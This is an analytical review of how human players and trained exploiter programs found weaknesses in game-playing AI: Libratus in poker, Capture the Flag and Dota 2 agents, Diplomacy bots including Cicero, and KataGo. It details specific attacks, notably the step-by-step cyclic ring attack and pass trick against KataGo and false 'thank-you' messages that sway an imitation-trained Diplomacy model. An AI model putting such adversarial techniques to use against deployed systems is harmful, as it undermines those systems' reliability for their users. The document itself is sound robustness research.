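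The test can also miss weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling tried it on a program that distinguished every hand but planned for very few bet sizes. When the test was limited to those sizes, it lost 536 units per hand, although a full best response would have won 90. With 56 sizes available, it won 2,403. An obvious strategy for a human opponent was therefore to try unusual bet sizes.

### Libratus and its overnight repairs

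In January 2017 four professionals who specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em played against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report that the match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands, an average of 30,000 per player. The prize pool was $200,000, and most of it depended on how well each professional did compared with the others. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat all four players individually.

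Libratus played the first two betting rounds mainly from a strategy computed in advance. This strategy covered many bet sizes, but the program had to round unusual bets to a nearby size, which left small gaps in its play. From the third round on, it computed a new, more detailed strategy during the hand and responded to the exact amount the opponent had bet.

The overnight repairs dealt with the gaps in the first betting round. At the end of each day, Libratus combined the bets of all four professionals and searched for sizes they used often that were far from any in its prepared strategy. It usually selected three, because the available computers could handle only about that many in 24 hours. It computed a response to each one overnight and added the response to its strategy if the calculation had converged well enough by morning. Libratus used the professionals' bets mainly to choose which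 of its own weaknesses to fix first, rather than to exploit their mistakes, and the fixes would work against anyone.

The professionals were therefore playing an opponent that could change overnight. A bet size that was profitable one afternoon might not work the next morning, and one player's discovery could lead to a repair that affected all four. Libratus also randomly changed its own bet sizes by up to 8 per cent in the later betting rounds, which made its patterns harder to learn. The margin of 147 is a rating for Libratus together with its computers, its data on the opponents and its nightly repairs. An operator who kept all of that running could reasonably use the margin as a forecast, but it would be a less certain guide to how a frozen copy would perform.

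A frozen copy of the program might have done just as well. The repairs covered only a few bet sizes in one betting round, and the professionals may have had no exploit worth much to begin with. No second group of professionals played an unrepaired version, so we can't tell how much the repairs contributed. The daily results are too noisy to settle the question. Brown and Sandholm's reported significance level implies a standard error of about 40 units per hand for the whole match, and about 80 for a comparison between the first ten days and the last ten. The professionals could therefore have improved by 150 units per hand, as much as their entire losing margin, and the change would still have been hard to distinguish from luck.

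### What has changed since PsOpti

PsOpti1 and the programs that Lisý and Bowling tested are now historical examples. In limit hold'em, Johanson calculated that programs from the 2010 competition had exact worst-case losses of 0.135 to 0.422 small bets per hand. The strategies that Polaris used in its 2008 win had worst-case losses of 0.227 to 0.264. In 2015, Johanson and his colleagues at Alberta essentially solved the game with Cepheus, a program whose strategy took more than 900 processor-years to compute and 11 terabytes to store. PsOpti's calculations had taken less than a day and two gigabytes of memory.

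No-limit hold'em is too large to solve in this way, but the method Libratus used in the later betting rounds removes much of the weakness to unusual bets. In a small version of poker, Brown and Sandholm found that working out a new response to each unexpected bet, instead of rounding the bet, cut the worst-case loss from 1,465 units per hand to 119. One advantage over overnight repair is that this method does not depend on an opponent finding the gap first.

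Cepheus is also a fixed opponent, but a player in Rao's position would find almost nothing to exploit. Practice could still help people make fewer mistakes and lose less to it, though over many hands even a perfect player could do little better than break even.

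## Capture the Flag and Dota 2: game testers and the public look for winning strategies

Poker researchers found ways to calculate at least a lower limit on what a well-informed opponent could win from their programs. That calculation is much harder for a fast video game, so DeepMind and OpenAI let people look for weaknesses instead. DeepMind gave two professional game testers hours of practice against its Capture the Flag agents, and OpenAI opened its Dota 2 agents to the public for a long weekend. Both sets of agents had already beaten people comfortably, but in both cases a few people then found a way to win repeatedly.

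### Capture the Flag: a rating from nine short games

Capture the Flag is a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team has a flag at its base and tries to carry the other team's flag home. Players can "tag" opponents to send them back to base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents by having them play one another in about 450,000 games. They called the agents FTW, for "For the Win". A program generated the maps, so the agents could not rely on memorising a single layout.

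The researchers then recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games. Each person played two games against simple scripted bots, followed by seven in randomly mixed teams of people and agents. The players could not talk to each other, and nobody told them which of the others were agents. Each game lasted five minutes, so each person played for 45 minutes in total.

Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported ratings of 1600 for the agents, 1300 for strong human players and 1050 for average ones. The "strong" players were the eight of the 40 with the best results in the same tournament, so their 1300 rating probably reflects some good luck.

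These ratings differ from chess ratings in that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. Two agents therefore lead two strong human players by 600 points, and under the Elo formula the humans have about a 3 per cent chance of winning. Two average players would win about one game in 560. In the tournament, pairs of humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents.

### Two testers learn one map

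Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to team up against two of the agents and see whether they could find an exploit. The testers could talk to each other, and they began on one complex map that the agents had not trained on. They played exploratory games to map the routes the agents preferred, then coordinated their flag runs to avoid those routes. After six hours they were winning consistently.

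In a second test, every game took place on a newly generated map. This time the testers found no reliable way to win.

| | Tournament | First exploit test | Second exploit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 40 people in random teams | Two professional testers | The same two testers |
| Could they talk? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Map | Generated maps that nobody had seen | One complex map throughout | A new generated map each game |
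| Practice | Nine games in all | Six hours | Twelve hours |
| Result | Agents rated 300 points above strong players | Testers won consistently | Testers won 25%, drew 6.3% |

The preprint does not say clearly whether the twelve hours include the first six, but IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind gets software agents to work together* describes them as a total, which suggests that they do. The preprint's main text reports only the second test, and the testers' success on the fixed map appears in the supplement. Someone who read only the main text would think that two professionals had tried for twelve hours and never got the better of the agents.

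The same testers did worse in the second test, even though they faced the same kind of agents and had more experience playing them. Most of what they had learned was evidently how the agents moved around a single map. They had added detail to their drawings with each game on that map, but the drawings were useless when the map changed every five minutes. The testers then had to learn each new layout and guess the agents' routes while already playing for points.

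The fixed map was also particularly complex, whereas the second test used the kind of map that the agents had trained on, so the agents may have been weaker on the fixed map. The researchers could have separated these explanations by keeping an ordinary map fixed or by using a series of complex ones, but they report neither test.

Varying the maps therefore probably protected the agents, but only by making their habits harder to exploit. The agents presumably still had favourite routes on every map, and an opponent who could predict those routes from the layout alone might still have won. This protection also lasts only while the maps keep varying. Someone who planned to release the agents on a single popular map would learn more from the six-hour test than from the twelve-hour one.

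The testers did better against the agents than the tournament ratings implied. They won 25 per cent of their games, or 28 per cent counting draws as half a win, which puts each tester only about 80 points below an agent. The tournament had put strong players 300 points below, which implied that a pair of them would win about one game in thirty. Practice may have closed much of that gap, but the testers could also talk to each other and may have been better players to begin with. Nobody reported how they did in their first hour, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

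The testers may also have played very few games. Four wins and one draw in 16 games would give exactly the reported percentages, as would eight wins and two draws in 32. If they played only 16, their true win rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7 to 52 per cent.

Practice could not remove some of the agents' advantages. On average, they tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and they hit 80 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) also describes a follow-up with agents trained to play while seeing everything 267 milliseconds late. Testers who were looking for exploits won 30 per cent of games against them, strong players 21 per cent and intermediate players 12 per cent. Fast reactions were therefore only part of the agents' strength, and looking for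 exploits seems to have given the testers a fairly small edge over good players.

### The 2017 Dota 2 bot beats professionals, then loses to the public

People can reuse more of what they learn from one game to the next in Dota 2, because the map is always the same. Each player controls a hero with special abilities, and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along lanes towards the enemy's buildings. A normal game has five heroes on each side, lasts around 45 minutes, and ends when one team destroys the other's main building, the Ancient. Some tournaments also include one-against-one games, and OpenAI built a bot for those first.

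OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results from one week that August. It won 26 of 27 games against six current or former professionals. The first three agreed that Sumail, a top one-against-one player, would work out how to beat it. Sumail lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable, although he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

OpenAI kept improving the bot between matches that week. The bot's one loss was to a professional called Pajkatt, who bought an unusual item early, lured the bot into a fight and used the item to heal. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent who had that item so early. OpenAI added the purchase to the bot's training, so professionals who played later in the week faced a bot that Pajkatt's discovery had helped to strengthen.

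OpenAI also set up the bot at an event during the same tournament, where players could try to beat it by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit that worked:

- A player could attract the bot's creeps just as they appeared and lead them around the map. After several waves, dozens of creeps were chasing the player, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
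- Two cheap items made a player much faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, which the player then had to turn into a second.
- A player could kill the bot almost immediately by landing three to five attacks in quick succession. Several players with a matchmaking rating of 6,000 to 7,000 managed this. (Matchmaking ratings are Dota 2's own skill scale, on which 58 per cent of players were below 3,000.)

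The third exploit takes a lot of skill, but the first depends mainly on knowing that it works. A player who had read about the first would have had a much better chance than an equally good player who had not. Another odd idea, distracting the bot with couriers (the units that deliver items), failed.

Some of the people who beat the bot had lower matchmaking ratings than professionals who had lost to it. Arteezy, who lost 10–0, was rated 10,000. He was playing a match, while the people at the event had more than 1,000 games in which to look for anything that would confuse the bot. OpenAI says the exploits worked because the bot could still become confused in situations very different from those it had seen. The bot had learned by playing against itself, so it was unlikely to have encountered a player who ran around the map followed by a crowd of creeps.

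OpenAI does not report how many of the 1,000 games people won, so the public's win rate can't be compared with the professionals' one win in 27. The event revealed specific exploits, but not how often a newcomer would find one.

### OpenAI Five meets the public

OpenAI Five was a set of five neural networks that played the full team game, but with only 17 of its 117 heroes and without a few items. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, points out that OG was by then only about the eleventh-best team in one ranking, but also that Five had privately beaten three other professional teams 2–0 each.

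Before opening the system to the public, OpenAI (2019) said it had known that clever strategies could exploit the one-against-one bot but did not know how exploitable Five was. The public test, called OpenAI Five Arena, ran for 78 hours, from the evening of Thursday 18 April to midnight on Sunday. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the agents' learning, so every team faced the same opponent.

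Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4 per cent. It lost the other 42 games to 29 teams.

These totals count an abandoned game as a win for Five, which never quit. People often left when they were losing, and sometimes as soon as they disliked the choice of heroes, before the main game had begun. Abandoned games accounted for 3,140 of Five's wins. Five won 4,075 of the other 4,117 games, or 99.0 per cent. Most of the people who left would probably have lost, so counting their games as wins does not distort the win rate much. But it overstates how much people searched for weaknesses, since a team that leaves before the fighting starts has not tested anything.

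One team won ten games in a row. Press reports differ on how many other teams won more than once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three other teams each won three in a row. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* says that four teams won two in a row and three won three, apparently counting the team that won ten among the three. Neither version fits the totals from Berner and colleagues, which are 42 wins shared by 29 teams. On those totals, only 13 wins came after a team's first, and the ten-game run accounts for nine of them. That leaves four, so at most four other teams can have won more than once, and at most two of those can have won three times.

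ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the most successful team played. The team attacked buildings along separate lanes and avoided big fights. It also stopped Five's creeps before they could reach its base, because buildings are much harder to damage without creeps. Its players used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to hit a building and run. Five was slow to defend its Ancient, so once the Ancient was exposed, the team destroyed it quickly with items bought for the purpose.

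Berner and colleagues write that Five relied heavily on large group battles. Teams that used this strategy avoided those battles, which gave Five fewer chances to do what it did best. Hand-written rules controlled some of Five's behavior, such as the order in which its heroes bought items. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that some weaknesses came from scripted parts of the system, which more training would not change, but that Five could have learned to deal with invisibility. The agents that people played in the Arena had no opportunity to learn, so the same plan could work ten times.

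### What the 99.4 per cent is an average of

Teams played Five only 2.3 times on average, and 44 per cent of all the games were a team's first. The 99.4 per cent win rate is therefore a good estimate of how Five would do against the next team to sign up, but most of the teams it is based on had very little experience of Five. The ten-game winning run shows that a team could beat Five repeatedly once it had a plan that worked.

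The two results, which Canaan and colleagues report in the same sentence, are consistent because ten games are only 0.14 per cent of the total. If Five had won all ten, its overall record would have rounded to 99.6 per cent.

The run of ten wins is also far too long to be an ordinary team's luck. At the public's average win rate of 0.6 per cent, it would essentially never happen. Even a team that won half its games would have only about one chance in a thousand of winning all of a given ten. The team that did it may have had several attempts, but by then its chance of winning each game was probably well above a half.

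GamesBeat also reports a 24 per cent win rate for the teams that won at least once. If that rate pools all their games, these 29 teams played about 175 games in total, or about six each, while the other teams averaged just over two.

| Games counted | Five's win rate |
|---|---|
| All games | 99.4% |
| Games that nobody abandoned | 99.0% |
| Games against teams that won at least once | About 76% |
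| The best team's ten-game run | 0% |

The last two rows select teams or games by their results, so they are not forecasts. The third row includes a team that got lucky once but leaves out an equally good team that didn't. It is also unclear whether the winning teams did well because they had played more, or kept playing because they were good. To find out, a researcher would need each team's results in order, including those of teams that kept trying and never won.

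The repeat winner's effect on Five's future record depends on how many other teams could copy its strategy. Suppose that teams who knew the strategy would win 80 per cent of their games against Five, which is only a guess, and that all other teams would do as badly as in the Arena. Five would win about 91 per cent of its games if informed teams played one in ten of them, and about 60 per cent if they played half.

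The winning strategy may have been difficult to copy. GamesBeat reports that 115 players beat Five in competitive games and that their average matchmaking rating was 6,500, which is very high. The first team to win, Alpha Red, was a professional team from Thailand. Avoiding fights and attacking in several places is easy to describe, but five people have to carry it out against agents that react quickly and make few simple mistakes.

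### Few exploiters in three days

OpenAI saw the Arena as good evidence that Five was robust. Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord, and Brockman said that the community had catalogued every weakness but that nobody had found the sort of easy exploit that works against bots with human-written rules. More than 99 per cent of teams never won a game. The 2017 bot did much worse. Players found three kinds of exploit against it in about 1,000 games, and at least one of them needed little skill.

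A weakness that any competent team could stumble on would probably have shown up in the thousands of Arena games, and a flaw that only one team can use repeatedly is less serious for most purposes. The Arena also gives better evidence than a match against professionals, because so many different people tried different things. The eight professional games had not revealed the weakness used by the team that won ten games.

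The Arena was short, though, and individual players had little time to learn. Nobody won until six hours and nine minutes after it opened, by which time Five had played 459 games. GamesBeat reports that players spent an average of two and a half hours with Five, a figure that appears to include games with the agents as teammates. The Capture the Flag testers, who were professionals working on a single map, needed six hours of practice to win consistently. One Arena player played for nearly 30 hours, but most played for far less than six.

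OpenAI Five beat the public in 99.4 per cent of games, but a later experiment showed that a stronger opponent could beat it almost every time. Berner and colleagues used the final version of their code to train a second system, Rerun, which learned mainly by playing itself, with some games against its own earlier versions. Rerun eventually won more than 98 per cent of games against the final OpenAI Five. It was a stronger player in general and had not trained specifically to exploit Five. A best response to Five would do at least as well, so Five's worst-case win rate was below 2 per cent. People would not necessarily have come close to Rerun's win rate with practice.

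OpenAI announced Five's retirement from competition three days before the Arena opened and described the Arena as the final test. Nobody found out whether other teams could have learned the winning strategy over months of play on a public ladder.

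## Diplomacy: two top players try to exploit three agents

In Capture the Flag and Dota 2, a few people found a winning strategy once they had enough time or attempts. Gray and colleagues report the opposite for the board game Diplomacy. They invited two of the world's best players to look for weaknesses in SearchBot, their 2020 program, and over 35 games the pair scored less than half of what an average player gets. This result makes it unlikely that SearchBot has a large weakness that strong players would quickly find, but 35 games are too few to establish that it is "unexploitable by expert humans", as the paper's abstract claims.

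### Seven players and no talking

Each of the seven players controls a European power on a map with 34 supply centres, and anyone who holds 18 of them wins outright. Every turn, the players write orders for all their units and reveal them simultaneously. Equal forces block each other, so an attack usually needs support from another player's units, and players form alliances that they later break. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit.

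The seven players' scores in each game add up to 100 per cent, so the average is always 14.3 per cent. An outright winner gets all the points. If the players agree to a draw, Gray and colleagues usually divide the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of supply centres. Four survivors with 12, 10, 7 and 5 centres would score about 45, 31, 15 and 8 per cent.

### SearchBot among strangers

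SearchBot builds on a neural network that imitates people. Gray and colleagues trained this network, which they call the blueprint, on 46,148 online games, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. On each turn, SearchBot lists some likely moves for every power and estimates what would happen if everyone played like the blueprint afterwards. It then computes an approximate equilibrium for that one turn and chooses its move from that equilibrium. DipNet, a program from 2019, also imitates human players but does not search.

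SearchBot's score of 26.6 per cent came from 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57. It ranked 17th out of 901 no-press players on a rating system similar to Elo that the site's players use.

The opponents had little chance to learn how SearchBot played. A game commonly took one or two months and the whole test took three, so few people can have finished one game against it and started another. They would also have had trouble recognising it, because it played anonymously and under more than one account. The researchers also fixed bugs, improved the algorithm and updated the model during the test. The 26.6 per cent is therefore close to a first-session rating for a series of slightly different programs.

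Other players might start to copy a strong program's style, and once enough of them did, someone could look for a strategy that beats it. Gray and colleagues therefore also tested the extreme case, in which one player faces six copies of the same program. The program's exploitability is the amount by which the best possible seventh player would exceed 14.3 per cent, averaged over the seven powers.

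### Two experts against six copies

Doug Moore and Marvin Fried finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, which many players regard as the world championship for the version in which players talk to each other. In each game, one of them played against six copies of DipNet, the blueprint or SearchBot. Together they played each power five times against each program, for 35 games per program and 105 in all.

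| Human's power | Score against DipNet | Score against the blueprint | Score against SearchBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Turkey | 45.1% | 40% | 0% |
| Austria | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Russia | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Germany | 40% | 33% | 0% |
| England | 28.4% | 20% | 0% |
| France | 20% | 4.3% | 40% |
| All games | 39.1% | 22.5% | 5.7% |

The experts clearly had an exploit against DipNet, or were at least much better at the game. Against SearchBot, their 40 per cent score as France almost certainly came from two outright wins in five games. They scored nothing in the other 33 games, so SearchBot's copies either eliminated them or won outright.

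Two wins in 35 games are consistent with a true win rate of about 1 to 19 per cent. The top of that range is above 14.3 per cent, an even share among seven players, so the experts may have had a small edge and been unlucky. A player with exactly a one-in-seven chance of winning each game would win two or fewer of the 35 about one time in nine. But the experts are very unlikely to have found an exploit as effective as the one against DipNet.

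The comparison with the blueprint is weaker. The experts' 22.5 per cent amounts to about eight wins, and a gap as wide as eight to two would turn up about one time in twelve between two equally difficult programs. Gray and colleagues repeat the abstract's strong claim in their introduction, writing that an expert cannot exploit SearchBot even by playing it repeatedly. When they discuss the experiment, they acknowledge that the sample is relatively small and conclude more cautiously that the results suggest SearchBot is less exploitable than earlier programs, which fits the evidence much better.

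### The order of play and the missing learning curve

For each power, the experts played all their games against DipNet first, then the blueprint, then SearchBot. Before facing SearchBot as Austria, they had played Austria ten times, each time against six copies of either DipNet or the blueprint. This practice should have helped them, especially since SearchBot uses the blueprint to predict every player's moves, so their low score makes SearchBot's result more impressive. But they may have been tired by then, or have kept trying tricks that had worked on the weaker programs. Gray and colleagues could have separated these effects by varying the order.

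The experts also had little time to learn any one situation. They played only five games with each power against SearchBot, and Austria, in the middle of the map, needs a different plan from Turkey, at its edge. The Capture the Flag testers had a similar problem when the map kept changing, and won consistently only when it stayed the same. Both apparent wins against SearchBot came with France, so it would have been the obvious power to keep playing, although two wins assigned at random would fall on the same power about 12 per cent of the time.

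Gray and colleagues break the scores down by program in their main results and by power in an appendix, but neither breakdown shows the games in order, so the study has no learning curve. The two wins could be the first sign that the experts had learned something if they played France last, but were more likely luck if they played it first. With so few wins, knowing the order would probably not have helped much.

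The experts failed to exploit SearchBot even though it was probably playing at a weaker setting than in most of the public games. The copies they faced took about two minutes per turn, compared with about 20 in those games, and considered fewer moves.

### What six copies leave untested

A person who faces six copies of one program is in an unusual position, because nobody else at the table plays like a human. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) shows how much this can matter, using DORA, a program that learned entirely by playing itself. A program trained on human games lost badly when it played alone against six DORAs, but a lone DORA did no better than average against six human-trained programs. Each was at a disadvantage when all the other players played differently from it.

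SearchBot learned from human games and did well as the only program among people, so this probably explains less of the experts' result than it would with DORA. Still, someone on webDiplomacy would usually face one SearchBot and five other people, and could use the people against the program, which the experts had no chance to try.

SearchBot had at least one flaw that an opponent might have exploited in such a game. Gray and colleagues found that when one power was about to win and the others needed to unite against it, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking its potential allies. In some of these positions, its short list of candidate moves contained nothing that could prevent the loss. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed several of SearchBot's public games and rated one of them two out of ten. In that game, SearchBot played France and kept fighting Germany when it needed to help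 stop another player from winning.

An opponent who knew about this flaw could try to take an early lead and rely on SearchBot to keep the other players busy. Against six copies of SearchBot, the flaw might instead hurt the human, who would need the other copies' help to stop whichever one was ahead. Nobody has tested either idea.

### What trained exploiters found

Gray and colleagues also trained programs to exploit the agents, as the experts had tried to do. Each exploiter began as a copy of the agent it faced, so it would be expected to score 14.3 per cent before further training. Against the blueprint, exploiters eventually scored at least 54 per cent.

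As with the poker exploiters, 54 per cent is only a lower bound on what the best response would score. BRBot, a much simpler program in the same study, suggests that a higher score was possible. It looks up how likely the blueprint is to make each move and picks its own best reply for the current turn. BRBot scored 69.3 per cent against six copies of the blueprint, though in a less random setting that was probably easier to exploit. Against six SearchBots, it scored only 11.1 per cent.

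Lower bounds can also make it hard to tell which of two programs is harder to exploit. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested several agents with a quick exploiter and then with the best exploiter found for each agent. Two of the newer agents looked less exploitable than an imitation-learned one against the quick exploiter, but the difference was less clear against the best ones.

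SearchBot was too slow to train an exploiter against, because an exploiter has to play a huge number of games and SearchBot needed at least a minute per turn even at its fastest. Gray and colleagues instead recorded SearchBot playing against itself and trained a network, SearchBot-clone, to imitate its moves. The clone could move almost immediately, and an exploiter scored at least 42 per cent against it.

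SearchBot may not share the clone's weakness. The clone learned which moves SearchBot tends to make, but it does not run the search that produces them. An exploiter can steer the game into positions that rarely came up in the recorded games, where the clone's moves are less reliable. SearchBot would run a new search in the same position and might find a good move. The researchers say that SearchBot is almost certainly far less exploitable than its clone, and that 42 per cent is probably an upper limit on what a similar exploiter would score against SearchBot itself.

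That seems plausible, but it is an untested judgement. The 42 per cent is a lower bound for the clone, but it has not been proven to be a lower or upper bound for SearchBot. The clone's exploiter could have played a few dozen games against SearchBot itself as a check, which should have been feasible, since the experts played 35. Gray and colleagues report no such games.

They did measure SearchBot's exploitability within a single turn, and it fell towards zero as the search ran for longer. But this calculation allows only the moves on SearchBot's own list and assumes everyone plays like the blueprint afterwards. A strategy can be nearly perfect in a simplified game and still have weaknesses in the real one, as with PsOpti1 in poker.

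The blueprint is the only program that both the experts and an exploiter played against, at the same level of randomness. The experts scored 22.5 per cent and the exploiter at least 54. Two of the best players in the world had therefore exploited only a small part of the blueprint's weaknesses, so their failure against SearchBot is only weak evidence that it had none to exploit.

### Hundreds of games against DipNet

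Thirty-five games are few compared with what some hobbyists play. In *Bot Talk*, a thread on webDiplomacy's forum (CaptainFritz28, V+ and kestasjk, 2023), kestasjk, who develops the site, says that Philip Paquette, whose team built DipNet, created the standard no-press bots that people can play against there. Kestasjk has never beaten these bots, but says that some players can do so fairly consistently.

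In August 2023, one player reported 181 outright wins in 441 games, or 41 per cent, in another thread, *Are Bot Games Gunboat?* ("gunboat" is another name for no-press). By the following February he had played 511 games, and the percentages he gave imply 211 wins. He had therefore won 30 of the last 70, or 43 per cent, so he seems to have stopped improving much. He won 68 per cent of his games as Turkey but only 19 per cent as Austria, so an average over five games with one power can be very rough.

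A contributor to the same thread did not win for about the first six months, and advised a beginner that trial and error would reveal the "bot mannerisms". Another player noticed that when a bot fails to take a supply centre, it keeps trying, apparently forever. These are personal reports, and the site's settings may differ from those in the experts' test. But they suggest that people learn DipNet's habits over many games, and that practised players can do about as well against it as the two experts did.

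No such record exists for SearchBot. Kestasjk writes that the site doesn't run the stronger no-press bots from Meta (formerly Facebook) because they need more computing power and few people want harder opponents; most requests are for easier ones.

### Cicero, which negotiates in words

Meta's later program Cicero plays the full game, with private messages between players. A planning system chooses its moves, and a language model writes messages to fit them (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022 and had an average score of 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

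The researchers did not measure whether people adapted to Cicero, and the league made adapting difficult. Players could not see each other's usernames, and nobody told them during the study that Cicero was in their games. A person can hardly learn an opponent's habits without knowing which games it played in. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain that they expected players to identify the program and treat it differently. In an earlier no-press study, several people had tried to work out which player was the AI so that they could attack it. Cicero's score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do against players who could identify it.

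Eighteen people played Cicero between five and 11 times each, according to Brown and colleagues' list of every player's number of games and average score. They filled 129 of the 240 human places. Their average works out at 14.4 per cent per game, compared with 10.0 per cent for everyone else. This might reflect learning, but better players may have entered more games, and the list does not give results in chronological order. The researchers presumably have the dates of all 40 games, so they could check whether these 18 players improved.

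Language also gives people new ways to exploit a program, including one that anyone could learn from a single sentence. Brown and colleagues show that a program trained only to imitate human players will respond to a false thank-you as if it were real. In one position, such a program playing England was 94 per cent likely to send an army to Norway. After Russia thanked it for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which it had not agreed to do, it became 85 per cent likely to move the army there. In human games, people usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the program had learned to treat the message as a sign of one.

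The researchers say that Cicero's planning removes this weakness because it also considers whether a move would be in a player's interest. When they had Cicero send about four times as many messages, its score rose from 32.0 to 50.4 per cent against six imitation programs, but only from 14.3 to 15.7 per cent against six ordinary Ciceros.

Cicero does have a habit that regular opponents might be able to exploit. It writes messages that match the moves it is planning, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as largely honest. This can reveal information to an enemy, so Cicero blocks messages that it calculates would hurt its position. A player who knew that Cicero rarely lies could still trust its promises more than a human's, and might plan a betrayal around them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) develops ways to detect deception and persuasion by comparing players' messages with their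 orders. Applying these methods to each regular opponent's games in chronological order might show whether people had started to rely on Cicero's honesty.

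## Go: an amateur learns a winning strategy that a machine found

In Diplomacy, programs trained as exploiters found weaknesses that two of the world's best players had missed, but nobody tried teaching those exploits to a person. A person did learn such an exploit in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and co-author, learned the trained program's method by studying its games. He then won 14 of 15 games against the top bot on a public server, without computer help during play.

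Many enthusiasts and professionals have used KataGo as a practice partner since its release in 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. One person was able to learn to exploit it from a set of game records, although thousands of people had apparently not found it in years of ordinary practice.

### How the researchers trained the attacking program

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

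KataGo has a neural network, trained mostly on games against itself, that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move it also searches through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

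The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to beat KataGo, not imitate it. It searched ahead using its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It began by playing at random and would have lost every game to the full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions. Each time its win rate passed a set threshold, they moved it on to a stronger version or one with more search.

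The first attacker won with a trick that relied on the game ending when both players pass. It took one corner and left a few stones scattered around the rest of the board. KataGo's network rated its position as far ahead and passed, and the attacker passed too. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo got no points for areas that still had enemy stones in them, so it lost. This attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Timbers and colleagues' Go exploiter had won with a similar scoring trick.

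The researchers blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, and the first attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained a new attacker against the patched version, using about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and this attacker found the cyclic attack.

The new attacker found the attack slowly. After 220 million of its 545 million training steps, it consistently beat KataGo's network without search but won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits of search. If the researchers had stopped there, they could easily have concluded that search made KataGo safe.

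### The cyclic attack, step by step

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones in an area where KataGo is likely to surround it. The group looks lost.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, so that the ring has enemy stones on both sides.
4. The attacker fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures all of it at once.

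The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, follows one game against KataGo with 1,600 visits. The attacker opened with poor moves, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent. At move 20 the attacker began to build a square of four stones that any experienced player would have considered dead. At move 74 the attacker started to surround the ring of KataGo stones around that square, which took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine, who wrote the analysis, thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move. KataGo played elsewhere and lost by 83.5 points.

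KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning can swing sharply just before the capture. In another game on the same page, it was 91 per cent at move 248, below 1 per cent at move 250, above 99 per cent at move 254, below 1 per cent at move 266, back to 99 per cent at move 268, and below 1 per cent again at move 272. The attacker captured the ring on the next move.

David Wu, who created KataGo, hypothesises that the mistake comes from how the network counts liberties. Information about a group's liberties spreads through the network from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, and the network can't detect that it has returned to where it started, so it may count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues found that breaking the ring by changing one stone could shift KataGo's evaluation dramatically, even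 when it made almost no difference to the true state of the game. This is good evidence that the ring shape causes the mistake, though it doesn't confirm Wu's explanation of how. Rings are also very uncommon in normal games, so KataGo had little chance to correct the mistake by playing itself.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most games at every setting:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
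|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

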